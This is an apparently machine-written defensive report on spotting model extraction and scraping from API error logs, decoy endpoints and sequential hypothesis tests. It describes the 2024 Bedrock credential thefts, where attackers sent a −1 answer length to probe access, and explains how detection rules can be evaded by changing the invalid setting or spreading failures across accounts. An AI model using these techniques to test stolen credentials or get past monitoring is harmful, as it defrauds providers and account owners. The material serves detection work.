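# Decoy endpoints and error-traffic logs for detecting model extraction

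## How model extraction and scraping work through an API

Model extraction means building a copy of a machine-learning model, or of some of its abilities, from its answers to queries. This doesn't require the model's files, only an ordinary customer's access to an application programming interface (API), through which one program sends requests to another and receives replies. Scraping, the automated bulk collection of content from web pages or an API, uses the same kind of channel and leaves similar traces. AI companies and website owners would like to notice both early, preferably without reading everything their users send. Logs of requests that failed or got no answer might help, as might decoys that no ordinary user has reason to touch. Whether these help depends on what extraction looks like from the server's side.

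### From solved equations to distilled language models

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) defined model extraction in its present form. The attacker can send inputs to a target model $f$ and see its outputs, but knows neither its parameters nor its training data. The goal is to build a second model $\hat f$ that agrees with $f$ on nearly every input of interest. Learning theorists had already studied similar problems, mostly for models that return only a label. The commercial services of 2016 also returned a confidence value, often to many decimal places, and the extra digits made the models easy to copy.

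Logistic regression is the simplest case. The model takes an input $x$ with $d$ features and returns a probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+\beta)}}$$

where the weights $w$ and the constant $\beta$ are secret. Anyone who sees $p$ can turn the formula round:

$$w\cdot x+\beta=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Each query now yields one linear equation in $d+1$ unknowns, so $d+1$ linearly independent queries recover the model. In tests by Tramèr and colleagues, this took 41 queries on average and never more than 113. They also trained a classifier of handwritten digits in their own Amazon account and copied it through the live service with 650 queries, in 70 seconds, for seven cents.

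Decision trees can't be copied with algebra, so the researchers used the confidence value to identify which branch an input had reached, and varied one feature at a time until that value changed. When confidence values were withheld, the attacks on some kinds of model needed up to 100 times as many queries but still produced copies that matched the target on more than 99% of inputs.

None of this traffic was irregular, since the attacks used only the exposed API and did not try to bypass its authentication. For the equation-solving attacks, the queries could be random inputs sent in one batch. The most efficient attack on a tree at BigML, another of the services, used inputs that left some features blank, which BigML accepted. Extracting one tree took 1,150 queries with these incomplete inputs and 1,722 without them. If BigML had rejected them, each attempt would have appeared in its records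 as an error, so what an error log contains depends partly on which inputs the provider chooses to accept.

A large language model has far too many parameters to solve for like this, and it returns text. The usual method is distillation, in which a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Google researchers designed the technique in 2015 for image and speech recognition, according to the *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) of Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Developers now commonly use it to produce training data by prompting a strong model and keeping the replies. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

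Adversarial distillation is the same thing done to a language model without its provider's permission. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, lists the common methods. Some prompts ask the model to write out its reasoning on hard scientific problems. Others ask it to criticise and improve a chain of reasoning, or to grade another model's answers and explain the grades. The Forum concedes that all of these methods also have benign uses, so a single prompt is rarely enough to identify adversarial distillation.

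RAND's *Model Extraction* rates the difficulty of such copying as low to moderate, and describes it as relatively easy where a service has no access controls or query limits. But Toner points out that distillation cannot copy a whole model. It can replace or shorten some phases of a larger training process, and public evidence does not settle how much it has contributed to any competitor's progress.

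Scraping is simpler than model extraction because the scraper wants the content itself. It requests pages, follows their links and stores what comes back. Most public pages require no account, so a website has less information about its visitors than an API provider has about its users. The website can use the network address, the identifying details sent by the visiting software, and the order and timing of the requests.

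### The path of one request

Suppose a developer's program uses a language model to summarise a letter. The program, called the client, assembles a request in HTTP, the protocol web browsers also use. The request names an endpoint, an address where the service accepts one kind of request. The request also includes an API key, a secret string that links it to an account. Its body contains the model's name, some settings and the text of the letter.

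The client first has to open a connection. OpenAI's *Error codes* includes a class of failure for requests that never reach the company's servers, for example because of a firewall or a faulty security certificate. The client's own software reports these failures, and the provider may have no record of them. A request can also go unanswered because it arrives at an address where nothing is running, or at a service that silently drops it. Whoever runs that network can still log the time, the sender's address and the address the sender tried.

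A gateway receives incoming requests and passes them to the right machine. Another company may run part of this front layer. According to *Claude API errors*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, the network company Cloudflare rejects oversized requests before they reach Anthropic's API servers. A log kept only on those servers would therefore not include those rejections.

The service next checks the API key. It can record an identifier for the key, the account behind it, the sender's address, and whether the key is active, revoked or unknown. An unknown key belongs to no account, so the provider has little information beyond the address and the timing of the request.

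Input validation follows. Does the model exist? Does it accept these settings? Is the text short enough? Here a log can hold the requested model, the settings, the size of the request and the reason for a rejection. The prompt has already arrived with the request, so a provider could store that too, even though no model ever read it. A rate limiter then compares the account's recent use with its allowance, and can log both numbers. (Services differ in the order of these checks.)

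The model runs only at this point. The provider can record the answer, its length, how long it took to generate and why generation stopped. The provider then returns the answer with a three-digit status code. Anthropic also includes a unique request ID, which an engineer can use to find the request later.

### Status codes

Error codes that begin with 4 usually mean there is a problem with the request or the client's access, and those that begin with 5 usually mean there is a problem with the service.

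| Code | Meaning | An ordinary cause |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | The request succeeded | Normal use |
| 400 | The service cannot accept the form or content of the request | A setting that a newer model no longer supports |
| 401 | The key is wrong, revoked or expired | An old key in a forgotten script |
| 403 | The client lacks permission | A key without access to that resource, or a country the provider does not serve |
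| 404 | The address or resource does not exist | A typing error in the address |
| 422 | The format is correct but the service cannot process the request | A value that makes no sense to the service |
| 429 | The client has hit a rate or spending limit | A loop that runs too fast, or an empty prepaid balance |
| 500, 503, 504, 529 | The service has a fault, is overloaded or ran out of time | An outage |

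HTTP status codes vary more between services than the table suggests. T-Systems, a German provider of access to language models, lists 403 for a missing key and 401 for an invalid one in its *Error codes*. A customer who reaches a self-imposed spending limit usually gets a 400 from Anthropic and a 429 from OpenAI. Comparing error logs across services therefore requires the more specific error type returned with each code.

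A reply with an HTTP 200 status may still be incomplete. Many services stream replies piece by piece, and Anthropic warns that an error can occur after the server has sent the 200.

Harmless clients also repeat failed requests. Anthropic's official client library retries connection errors, rate limits and server faults twice by default, so one call can leave three lines in a log. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* notes that failed requests count towards the per-minute limit, so a careless retry loop prolongs the problem. UC San Diego, which runs its own gateway to language models, tells developers to retry connection failures, 429s and passing server errors, but to change the request or the access before repeating a 400, 401, 403, 404 or 422. A run of 429s is therefore weak evidence of extraction. A long run of 401s is more unusual for software that follows this advice,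 but plenty of software doesn't follow it.

### Why a refusal is usually a success

Requests that a model declines mostly do not appear among the API's errors. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes three cases. When a safety classifier, a program that looks for policy violations, stops an answer, the API returns a 200 status with a field that marks the reply as a refusal. When the model itself declines, the reply is ordinary text. Only input that fails a validation or copyright check gets a 400 error, so monitoring that counts only errors will miss the first two cases.

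According to an answer on the Microsoft Learn question forum, a filter in Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service checks the prompt before the model responds and returns a 400 error if it blocks the prompt, which sometimes happens with harmless input.

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists the policy categories that a refusal can carry. One covers requests that could help develop competing AI models, and another covers requests for the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in its answer. Refusals in these two categories are probably the closest thing to labelled extraction attempts in a provider's records, but they appear among the successful responses. If a customer has arranged for a second model to take over when the first declines, the reply may contain a normal answer, with the refusal visible only in the accompanying details.

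Anthropic charges for refusals in both categories, even when the model has produced no output, to disrupt large-scale attempts at circumvention. It reports few false positives in these categories, but harmless machine-learning work can still trigger the first. The second usually comes from prompts that ask for a scratchpad or a "reasoning" field, which ordinary developers also write. A provider that wants to use refusals as evidence has to log them separately and also work out who sent the requests.

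### Four stages, and where the errors should fall

In a large extraction, the extractor has to find access to the API, test it, collect the model's answers, and replace any access the provider blocks. A big operation will probably do all of this at once, with different accounts at different stages.

An attacker can get access by opening accounts under false names, buying from a reseller, or searching for leaked keys and unprotected servers. That last kind of search should produce 401s, 404s and requests to addresses that don't respond. The attacker then tests whether the key works, which models it can reach and how fast it can send requests. Wrong guesses at this stage result in a 403, a 404 or a 429.

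During harvesting, by contrast, nearly every request should be valid and return a 200, as in the attacks of 2016. The extractor wants answers, which errors don't contain, and its software works by this stage. High volume may cause some 429s and server errors, but busy legitimate customers cause those too.

When the provider closes an account, its keys stop working and the extractor has to find another way in. Regaining access can be a large part of the work. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes networks that replace each banned account with a new one. The campaigns it covers totalled over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account.

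The copying stage of an extraction should leave the fewest traces in error logs and decoys. If these tools are to expose an extraction, they will have to do so when the extractor is finding, testing or replacing access, because failures and contacts with decoys should cluster there. This is a hypothesis based on what the error codes mean and what an extractor needs, and it could be wrong in several ways. An extractor who buys working access skips the finding and testing, and leaves those failures to the reseller. A small extraction may need only one account and finish before anyone reacts. Honest newcomers also mistype keys and model names, so failures might cluster as predicted and still not distinguish extractors from other users.

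### Logs, decoys and the two ways to be wrong

An error-traffic log records failed and unanswered requests. A typical entry might include the time, network address, endpoint, key identifier if there was one, and type of error. Most services already keep a similar log because engineers use it to find faults. It does not need to contain prompts or answers, so it suits providers that would rather not read their customers' work. Its value as evidence is limited because it also records many errors caused by typos, outages and retries.

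A decoy endpoint, also called a honeypot, has no legitimate use and is run to record any contact with it. It might look like an unprotected server that offers a language model. Some decoys include a responder, which sends back plausible replies so that the visitor continues and reveals more. Customers have no reason to contact a decoy, so its record contains much less innocent traffic than an error log. It still contains some, because search engines and security researchers also scan the internet. A decoy records only those who come across it, and an extractor with a paid account on the real service may never do so.

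Any detector that works from such records can make two kinds of error. A false alarm occurs when it flags a harmless client, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless clients, or of harmless traffic samples, that it flags. A missed detection is an extraction that it does not flag. Raising the threshold for a flag reduces false alarms but increases missed detections. Toner expects that many measures against distillation would also flag legitimate activity and interfere with normal business.

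The rarity of extraction makes this worse. If a service had 100,000 accounts, 100 of them belonging to extractors, a detector that caught 90 of those 100 with a false-alarm rate of 1% would also flag 999 harmless accounts. About eleven of every twelve flagged accounts would belong to ordinary customers.

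## What failed and unanswered requests reveal

If extractors fail mostly while they find, test and replace access, the type of failure should give some idea of what they were doing, but legitimate software fails in the same ways. The table below pairs each failure with a stage of extraction that could cause it and a harmless fault that produces the same log entry. The pairings are based on how the services work, not on counts of real extraction attempts.

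### Eight kinds of failure

| Failure | Extraction stage that could cause it | Harmless fault with the same record | Fields that help to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid or revoked key | Finding access with leaked keys, or using a banned account's key | A typing error, or an old key still stored on the client | Whether the key ever existed, date of revocation, number of different keys from one address |
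| Region not served | Finding access from a country the provider excludes | A customer who is travelling, or an office network that connects through another country | Country of the address, billing country, the account's earlier locations |
| Unknown or retired model name | Testing which models a key can reach | A script that still names a retired model | The name requested, whether such a model ever existed, number of names tried |
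| Invalid parameter | Testing whether a key works | Software that nobody has updated for a new model | The parameter and its value, the error message, the client's earlier successes |
| Rate limit | Testing the permitted speed, or harvesting | A loop that runs too fast, or colleagues who share one limit | Requests per minute, whether the client waits as instructed |
| Exhausted quota | Harvesting, followed by a change of account | An empty prepaid balance | The specific error type, whether another account continues the same work |
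| Timeout | Harvesting long answers | A burst of load from other customers | Server load, other customers' timeouts, length of the answer requested |
| Dropped connection or no answer | Finding access by scanning for unprotected servers | A firewall, a misconfigured proxy or an idle connection | Sender, time, number of addresses the sender tried |

OpenAI returns a 401 error for a bad key, but also when the user has left the organisation that owns the key or when a request comes from an address outside the customer's approved list. When the key is at fault, the most useful field is probably the number of different keys that one address has tried, since an ordinary developer has only a few. However, an application that lets users supply their own keys can also produce a high count, because all their requests, including those with mistyped keys, may come from the application's single address.

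Region-based refusals are weak evidence of extraction because serious extractors avoid them. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it reports that AI labs get around this by buying from proxy services that resell access. The provider then sees the proxy's location and has no reason to refuse the request based on region.

Wrong model names or outdated settings in failed requests could come from an extraction campaign switching quickly to a new model, but ordinary customers also rush to try new models. During a campaign that Anthropic attributes to MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, nearly half the traffic moved to a newly released Claude model within 24 hours. Strange model names can also come from a different kind of attack. *OllamaDrama* (2026), a study of attacks on exposed language-model servers, recorded requests with a file path in place of the model name. The senders were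 exploiting a flaw in the server software to learn which files the machine held.

Honest customers also send waves of invalid parameters when new models come out. Claude 4.7 and later, for example, return a 400 error for the setting that turns on extended thinking in earlier models. The rejected value helps distinguish these mistakes from deliberate probing, because an outdated setting worked on some earlier model, while no model has ever accepted a request for an answer of minus one tokens (tokens are the pieces of words that models read and write). But a program that subtracts the prompt's length from the model's limit can produce a negative number by accident. To see the value, the provider has to store part of the rejected request, which may contain passwords or personal data.

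Rate and spending limits can cause enough failures to make ordinary use look suspicious. *Prompt Compression in Production Task Orchestration* (2026) reports an ordinary experiment with Claude in which 841 of 1,199 trials failed, mostly because the account had run out of credit. The software retried each failed request up to three times, so the provider may have logged more than 3,000 failures. A detector that looked only at the share of failed requests would probably have ranked this experiment among the most suspicious users. Such failures are also routine. The vendor Manifest reports in *OpenAI errors* that, in 30 days, 68 of the teams that route requests through it hit a rate limit and 55 had an authentication error.

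Timeouts often depend on other people's traffic. *Cancellation Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a server running a small open model. A 107-second burst of requests at 2.7 times the server's capacity left a backlog that needed about three minutes to clear. Callers were prepared to wait only about two minutes, so a caller who joined the queue at the end of the burst could not get an answer in time.

Shared gateways make it harder to tell who caused an error. *Cooldown Landmines* (2026) describes a test in which two users shared a Kong gateway, with an optional setting turned on that stops sending traffic to a server after three failures. One user's failures took the servers out of use, and the other user then received 503 errors even though the servers had recovered. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in such gateways, includes retry storms, which begin when a model provider fails. Before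 attributing a run of errors to one client, an investigator should check whether other clients failed at the same time.

A single wrong setting can break every connection a client makes. In *Trace2Policy* (2026), every call to a company's internal model returned a 502 error because the client's settings sent the traffic through a corporate proxy, and the model server didn't accept traffic from it. Someone scanning for unprotected servers instead shows up in the logs as one sender trying many addresses in a short time, but so do Shodan and Censys, two services that scan the internet for research.

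### The stolen AWS credentials of 2024

In a case that the cloud-security company Sysdig described in 2024, attackers made requests fail on purpose. They had broken into a system running a vulnerable version of Laravel, a framework for building websites, and stolen the keys to its owner's Amazon Web Services (AWS) account. AWS customers can use language models from several developers through a service called Bedrock, and the attackers wanted to know whether this account could reach Claude there.

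Sysdig found the tools behind the requests, including a script that could check credentials for ten AI services. The attackers asked the models no real questions during this checking phase. For Bedrock, they sent an otherwise valid request to run Claude but set the maximum answer length to −1, outside the permitted range of 1 to 1,000,000. This guaranteed an error, and the attackers used the type of error to check access. An "AccessDenied" error would have suggested that the credentials could not use the model. They received a "ValidationException", which meant that the credentials had access and that the owner had enabled the model.

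AWS logs such calls in CloudTrail, a record of actions in a customer's account. The entry that Sysdig published contains the access key (redacted), the sender's address, the region, the model, the client software, the error type and the error message, but not the prompt. The client software was Amazon's Python library, which many legitimate programs use, so that field would not have raised suspicion. The most informative field is the error message, which reports an impossible length.

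The attackers also asked AWS whether the account stored prompts and answers, a feature customers have to turn on separately. Sysdig connected this with OAI Reverse Proxy, a program that lets many people use a pool of keys without seeing them. The program rejects AWS keys if prompt logging is on, and a client that identified itself as this program tried to use the models during the attack. Sysdig therefore thought the attackers meant to sell access, and mentioned extracting training data only as another possible motive. It calculated that using the full allowance for Claude 2 in four regions could have cost the account's owner $46,080 a day.

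*When AI Gets Hijacked*, from Permiso, another security company, covers similar thefts from the same year. The attackers often just tried to run a model to see whether it worked. One published log entry, from 8 July 2024, shows the error "AccessDenied" and a message that the account has no access to the model. The paper also names log fields that can look suspicious. Legitimate requests made with long-lived AWS keys rarely list a web browser as the client software, and these keys should not be used for calls that AWS intends only for its own web console.

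Permiso had turned on prompt logging in a test account, so it could see what the intruders did next. Over two days they made more than 75,000 successful requests, almost all for sexual role-play. An error log could have revealed the intruders, but not what they wanted the model for. Sysdig later described another intrusion in which an attacker took AWS credentials from public storage and also used Bedrock at the victim's expense.

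All of these cases concern stolen access, which an extractor might well use because it hides their identity and someone else pays. But neither company showed that anyone had copied a model, and in the one case where the prompts are known, they had a purpose other than extraction.

### When CloudTrail recorded failures as successes

For about a month in 2024, CloudTrail stopped recording the error details that had exposed the −1 requests. According to Sysdig's account in *Bedrock Slip* (Brucato, 2024), its last correct entry for a ValidationException was from 8 July. After that, invalid requests still returned the error to the sender, but their CloudTrail entries lacked the error code and message, so the calls looked successful. Sysdig noticed on 16 July and told AWS the next day. AWS confirmed the fault on 22 July and reported on 9 August that it had fixed it. In the meantime, an attacker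 could have tested stolen credentials, received the usual informative error and left a record of apparently normal use.

A rule that searched CloudTrail for ValidationExceptions would have found none during this period. Brucato also worried about false alarms, because security teams often exclude failed calls to keep the number of alerts manageable, and their rules would have treated these failures as real use of a model.

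Sysdig also found failures that CloudTrail does not log. Bedrock has a second interface, Converse, for which Amazon's client software checks the common settings before it sends a request. If a setting is invalid, the user gets an error on their own machine and AWS has nothing to log. AWS said in November 2024 that it intended this behaviour but had not yet documented it. Attackers can't benefit from this, because the check happens before AWS tests the credentials. Settings specific to one developer's models still go to the server, and CloudTrail does log the error if one is invalid.

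Client-side software can misrecord errors too. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports 100 runs in which Claude tried to break into a test system. Of 1,135 calls to Claude, 91 failed because Anthropic's servers were overloaded, and the experiment's software recorded all 91 as refusals.

An error log is only as reliable as the software that records the errors, and the CloudTrail case shows that what the software records can change without warning. As a simple precaution, the log's owner can occasionally send an invalid request and check that the failure appears.

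### Detection rules for these errors

Several security companies have written rules that search a customer's logs for the Bedrock errors. Sysdig published one for the monitoring tool Falco alongside its account of the theft. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Detected Multiple Validation Exception Errors by a Single User* (2024) counts errors per user, and Datadog's *AWS Bedrock Enumeration via ValidationException* looks for errors about the one setting the attackers used.

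| | Sysdig | Elastic | Datadog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | CloudTrail | Bedrock's log of model calls | CloudTrail |
| Error | Any ValidationException from a call to run a model | Any ValidationException | A ValidationException whose message mentions the maximum answer length |
| Threshold | One error | More than three errors | A "spike", with no number in the documentation |
| Time window | None | One minute, per user and cloud account | None in the documentation |
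| Harmless cause named | None | Users who misunderstand how to access the models | Misconfigured applications, especially if the errors are frequent and come from a known user |

Elastic's rule checks the past hour of logs every ten minutes and rates its alerts high severity. Elastic also has a companion rule for repeated attempts to use models the account is not allowed to access. It lists overly strict permissions as a second harmless cause of those attempts.

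Alerts based on error counts can miss careful attackers while flagging broken software. The attackers in the Sysdig case needed only one failure for each key and region. Sysdig listed seven regions with Bedrock, so a script that tried them all within the same minute would trigger Elastic's rule if the customer collected logs from every region, but a script that tried one region a minute would not. A legitimate application with a bad setting that sent one request a second would fail 60 times a minute. Raising the threshold would therefore miss careful attackers long before it excluded broken software. Sysdig's threshold of one would catch the slower script, but every outdated script will also trigger it.

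Elastic's rule also depends on a log that customers have to switch on, and the attackers in the Sysdig case checked whether it was on. Anyone who checks first can discard the key before sending a model request. Datadog's rule is easy to avoid by putting the invalid value in another setting. Brucato gives the example of a negative value for top_k, which produces the same type of error but with a different message that Datadog's rule would not match.

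The investigation after an alert probably matters more than the count. Datadog advises checking whether the key belongs to a trusted application, whether the calls came from unexpected addresses or regions, and whether any calls succeeded around the same time. Elastic suggests looking at the user's other alerts from the past 48 hours. A single impossible request from a new address, followed by heavy successful use, would be far better evidence than 50 identical errors from a familiar application. (Statistical tests can also help to show whether a client's failures are systematic.)

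Two rules that Elastic added in June 2026 don't rely on errors. *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key* (2026) detects when a long-lived key is used to list the available models and then run one within 15 minutes, with both calls successful. An attacker who can list the models has less reason to provoke an error. *AWS Bedrock High-Frequency Single-Model Inference API Probing* (2026) counts calls to a single model, and Elastic acknowledges that a fixed threshold catches only high-frequency probing.

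### The missing measurement

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how often requests fail during a model extraction. The closest work, *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026), treats extraction traffic as a long series of individually plausible queries that become suspicious only in aggregate. This fits the expectation that most extraction requests succeed, but without a measured failure rate, nobody can tell how many extractions an error-based rule would miss.

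Some indirect evidence comes from software built to get free answers from models rather than copy them, since its operators also run into usage limits and expired credentials. In *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 513 open-source projects that turn free access to chatbots and coding assistants into unofficial APIs. They traced 1,588 paths from an incoming request to a model. On 357 paths, the software could retry a failed request or redirect it, and on 304 it selected or rotated accounts.

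The software's response depends on the failure. It may renew an expired credential, rebuild a broken session, or wait and retry after a temporary fault. When an account has used up its quota, some projects pass the error on to the user and others switch to another account. A switch in the middle of a request should leave a quota error on one account, followed by the same request from another. A provider could look for such pairs if it kept enough information to match the two requests.

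Some projects would not leave that trace. One picks a random account for each request and keeps it through all retries. Another, Antigravity-Tools-LS, records how much allowance each account has left and skips those with none, so it can change accounts without first causing an error. But Hou and colleagues found quota or availability checks on only 25 of the 1,588 paths, so most of this software probably still detects a used-up allowance from a failed request.

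## Testing whether a client's failures are systematic

A rule that counts failures within a time window, like Elastic's, ignores successful requests, so it treats four failures in four requests the same as four in a thousand. *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) describes a test that uses both successes and failures and needs no time window. The test was designed to detect portscans, in which an attacker tries many network addresses in search of a vulnerable server. The attacker doesn't know which addresses have a server, so most attempts fail. Legitimate visitors usually look up a server by name and rarely reach a dead address. Someone who tries leaked API keys or guesses model names also doesn't know which will work, so the test might also detect the early stages of model extraction.

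### A running likelihood ratio

The test compares two hypotheses about a client: $H_0$, that it is harmless, and $H_1$, that it is a scanner. Let $\theta_0$ be the probability that an attempt by a harmless client succeeds, and $\theta_1$ the same probability for a scanner. After $n$ attempts with outcomes $Y_1,\dots,Y_n$, the likelihood ratio is

$$\Lambda_n=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(Y_i\mid H_1)}{P(Y_i\mid H_0)}$$

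The ratio starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by $\theta_1/\theta_0$, which is less than 1, and each failure multiplies it by $(1-\theta_1)/(1-\theta_0)$, which is more than 1. A ratio of 50 means a scanner would be 50 times as likely as a harmless client to produce this series of outcomes.

The operator chooses a false-alarm rate $\alpha$ and a detection rate $\beta$. These determine an upper and a lower threshold:

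$$\eta_1=\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\qquad\qquad \eta_0=\frac{1-\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

The test flags the client if the ratio reaches $\eta_1$, clears it if the ratio falls to $\eta_0$, and otherwise continues with the next attempt. Any series of outcomes that reaches $\eta_1$ is at least $\eta_1$ times as probable for a scanner as for a harmless client, so $\eta_1$ can be at most the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate. With 99% detection and 1% false alarms, the thresholds are 99 and about 0.01.

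The success rates $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$ don't appear in the thresholds, but they determine how long the test takes. For a scanner, the average number of attempts is approximately

$$E[N\mid H_1]\approx\frac{\beta\ln\eta_1+(1-\beta)\ln\eta_0}{\theta_1\ln\frac{\theta_1}{\theta_0}+(1-\theta_1)\ln\frac{1-\theta_1}{1-\theta_0}}$$

The denominator is the average change per attempt in the logarithm of the ratio, and it shrinks quickly as the two success rates approach each other.

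### Two worked examples

Jung and colleagues assumed that harmless clients fail 20% of the time and scanners 80%. Each failure multiplies the likelihood ratio by 4, and each success divides it by 4. Three straight failures bring it to 64, and a fourth brings it to 256, above the threshold of 99.

Suppose instead that harmless API customers fail 5% of the time and extractors 20%. These rates are invented but probably more realistic for an extractor whose software mostly works. A failure still multiplies the ratio by 0.20/0.05, or 4, while a success now multiplies it by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84.

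| | Failure rates of 20% and 80% | Failure rates of 5% and 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of one failure | × 4 | × 4 |
| Effect of one success | × 0.25 | × 0.84 |
| Straight failures needed for a flag | 4 | 4 |
| Straight successes needed to clear a client | 4 | 27 |
| Average attempts before the test decides on a scanner or extractor | 5.4 | 32.2 |

With the lower failure rates, an extractor therefore needs about 33 requests on average. A client with 6 failures in 30 requests would have a ratio of 66, and one with 7 failures in 35 requests would have a ratio of 133. (The formula slightly underestimates the averages because it assumes the ratio stops exactly at the threshold. With the 20% and 80% rates, the ratio has to reach 256, and an exact calculation gives 6.6 attempts.)

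If extractors and harmless customers fail equally often, both factors are 1. The ratio never moves, and no number of requests helps.

### Results on two research networks

Jung and colleagues tested the method on a day of connection logs from the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which had about 6,000 machines, and a day of logs from the much smaller International Computer Science Institute. At the larger site, the test flagged 96% of the hosts the researchers regarded as scanners, and 96% of its flags were correct. Two widely used network monitors, Bro and Snort, caught 15% and 13% of the same hosts.

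The comparison is biased in favor of the new test. Neither monitor had flagged most of these "scanners", and the researchers had labelled them as likely scanners because more than 80% of the addresses the hosts tried had failed. A test based on failures was bound to do well on them, and the researchers concede that their argument is nearly circular. The result for speed is more convincing. On 121 scanners that Bro had identified by its own method, the sequential test needed an average of 4.0 addresses to detect a scanner, compared with 21.4 for Bro.

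The 4.0 is also lower than the predicted 5.4, probably because most real scanners at this site failed on every attempt, which extractors are unlikely to do.

The test needs a host to try at least four different addresses before it can reach a decision, so it could not classify most visitors. Of the 61,456 apparently harmless hosts that contacted the larger site, only 2,811 tried that many. The test cleared 2,343 of these, left 435 undecided and wrongly flagged 33.

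### Retries and shared addresses

The formulas assume that each attempt by a given kind of client has the same chance of success, regardless of how earlier attempts turned out. Jung and colleagues made this assumption more plausible by counting only a client's first contact with each address. If a program tried the same dead server a thousand times, the test would record one failure.

API errors often come in groups, so an API provider would need a similar rule. With the factor of 4, one failed call and its two automatic retries during an outage bring the ratio to 64, and the next failure takes it past 99. During a retry storm, this could happen to thousands of customers within seconds. The provider could exclude server faults and rate limits from the test, and count only the first use of each key, model name or setting. But many customers use only one key and one or two models, so the test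 would rarely have four outcomes.

Changes to the service, such as retiring a model, also temporarily raise the failure rate of harmless customers. The same problem occurs in computer networks, and Alsaleh and van Oorschot (2011), in *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, reconsidered the test for networks where machines and services appear and disappear.

Shared addresses caused many of the false alarms in Berkeley. Of the 33 harmless hosts that the test flagged, 29 were web crawlers or proxies. A proxy forwards requests from many people, some of whom may really be scanning. Jung and colleagues suggest stricter thresholds for such hosts, or blocks that expire after a time. An API provider can avoid part of the problem by testing each account separately, but this doesn't work for unknown keys, whose failures may be the most useful.

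Extractors can also spread their failures across accounts. Every new account starts with a ratio of 1, so an extractor who makes no more than three errors on each would never trigger the test. Jung and colleagues left out scans split among several machines, though they thought it might be possible to combine weak signals from different addresses. An API provider could combine signals across accounts only if it had other evidence that the accounts were connected.

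A portscanner can evade the test by mixing in connections to servers it already knows, which lowers the ratio. This takes a portscanner some effort, but an extractor does it automatically because extraction requires valid requests. With failure rates of 5% and 20%, about eight successes cancel one failure, so 600 successes on an account would offset more than 70 failures. The provider would do better to run a separate test on an account's first requests, made before the harvesting begins.

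### Error share in web-robot detection

Website operators have long used the share of failed requests to look for robots, usually along with many other features. Tan and Kumar (2001), in *Discovery of Web Robot Sessions based on their Navigational Patterns*, examined a month of logs from the University of Minnesota's computer science department. They grouped 1.6 million log entries into 180,602 sessions and calculated 26 attributes for each, including the share of requests with a status code of 400 or above. They trained decision trees to separate robots from people.

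The trees reached nearly 90% accuracy after four page requests. Tan and Kumar's list of the most useful attributes includes the share of image files, the breadth and depth of the visitor's path through the site, and the average time between requests. Error share isn't on that list, but one of the rules that the trees produced combines it with other behaviour. That rule labels a session as a robot if more than 10% of its requests fail, it lasts over half an hour, and it meets conditions on the breadth of its path and the files it requests.

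*Web Robot Detection in Academic Publishing* (2017) still lists the shares of successful requests, redirects, client errors and server errors among the typical features for this task. Recent figures on crawlers suggest that error share is unreliable by itself:

- SEOmator's *Crawl Waste Report 2026* (2026) quotes data from Cloudflare for the four weeks to 19 July 2026, in which only 45.9% of crawler requests returned a 200.
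- Search Engine Journal (2026) published figures from the vendor Alli AI in which OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot received a 200 for 99.9% of their requests. Microsoft's Bingbot received one for 98.4%.
- An earlier analysis of sites on the hosting company Vercel's network, also reported by Search Engine Journal, found that the ChatGPT and Claude crawlers spent over 34% of their requests on pages that did not exist.

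Crawlers from the same two companies can therefore fail on about one request in a thousand or on more than a third. The difference may come from the websites, since a site with many dead links returns 404s to anyone who follows them. Cloudflare's figure also includes redirects and requests that websites refused on purpose. A site that blocks crawlers raises their error share, so it can't treat those errors as independent evidence that they are crawlers. None of these sources gives a comparable figure for human visitors, so we can't tell from them how well error share separates crawlers from people today.

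Newer detectors use more detailed evidence. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a website to distinguish people and ordinary crawlers from six AI agents that can browse the web. They used the timing of requests, how the client set up its encrypted connection, the headers it sent, and mouse and keyboard behaviour. Their classifier identified every type of visitor correctly, but after only three requests its F1 score, which combines the share of cases found with the share of identifications that are correct, was just over 60%. The researchers chose the agents and gave them their instructions, so performance on a public website could be much worse.

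Cabri, Rovetta and Masulli (2019) also combined such features with the sequential method in *Online Web Bot Detection Using a Sequential Classification Approach*. They used a neural network to assess successive requests and a sequential test to decide when there was enough evidence. Their system classified nearly all sessions quickly and left very few undecided.

Short visits are still hard to classify. The *SkyServer Traffic Report*, which covers the first five years of a public astronomy database, describes typical crawler sessions of ten page views in 100 seconds, which a person could easily produce. The database's operators eventually gave up trying to use statistics to tell people from bots automatically.

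### When most alerts are false

An earlier example, in which one account in 1,000 belonged to an extractor, assumed a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cutting that rate to 0.3% would still leave most alerts false. Among 1,000,000 accounts, a detector that catches 90% of the 1,000 extractors would produce

$$1{,}000\times0.90=900\ \text{true alerts}$$

$$999{,}000\times0.003=2{,}997\ \text{false alerts}$$

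Only 23% of the flagged accounts would belong to extractors. Catching all 1,000 extractors would raise that share to 25%, because the number of false alerts would stay the same. For half of the alerts to be correct, the provider would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.09%.

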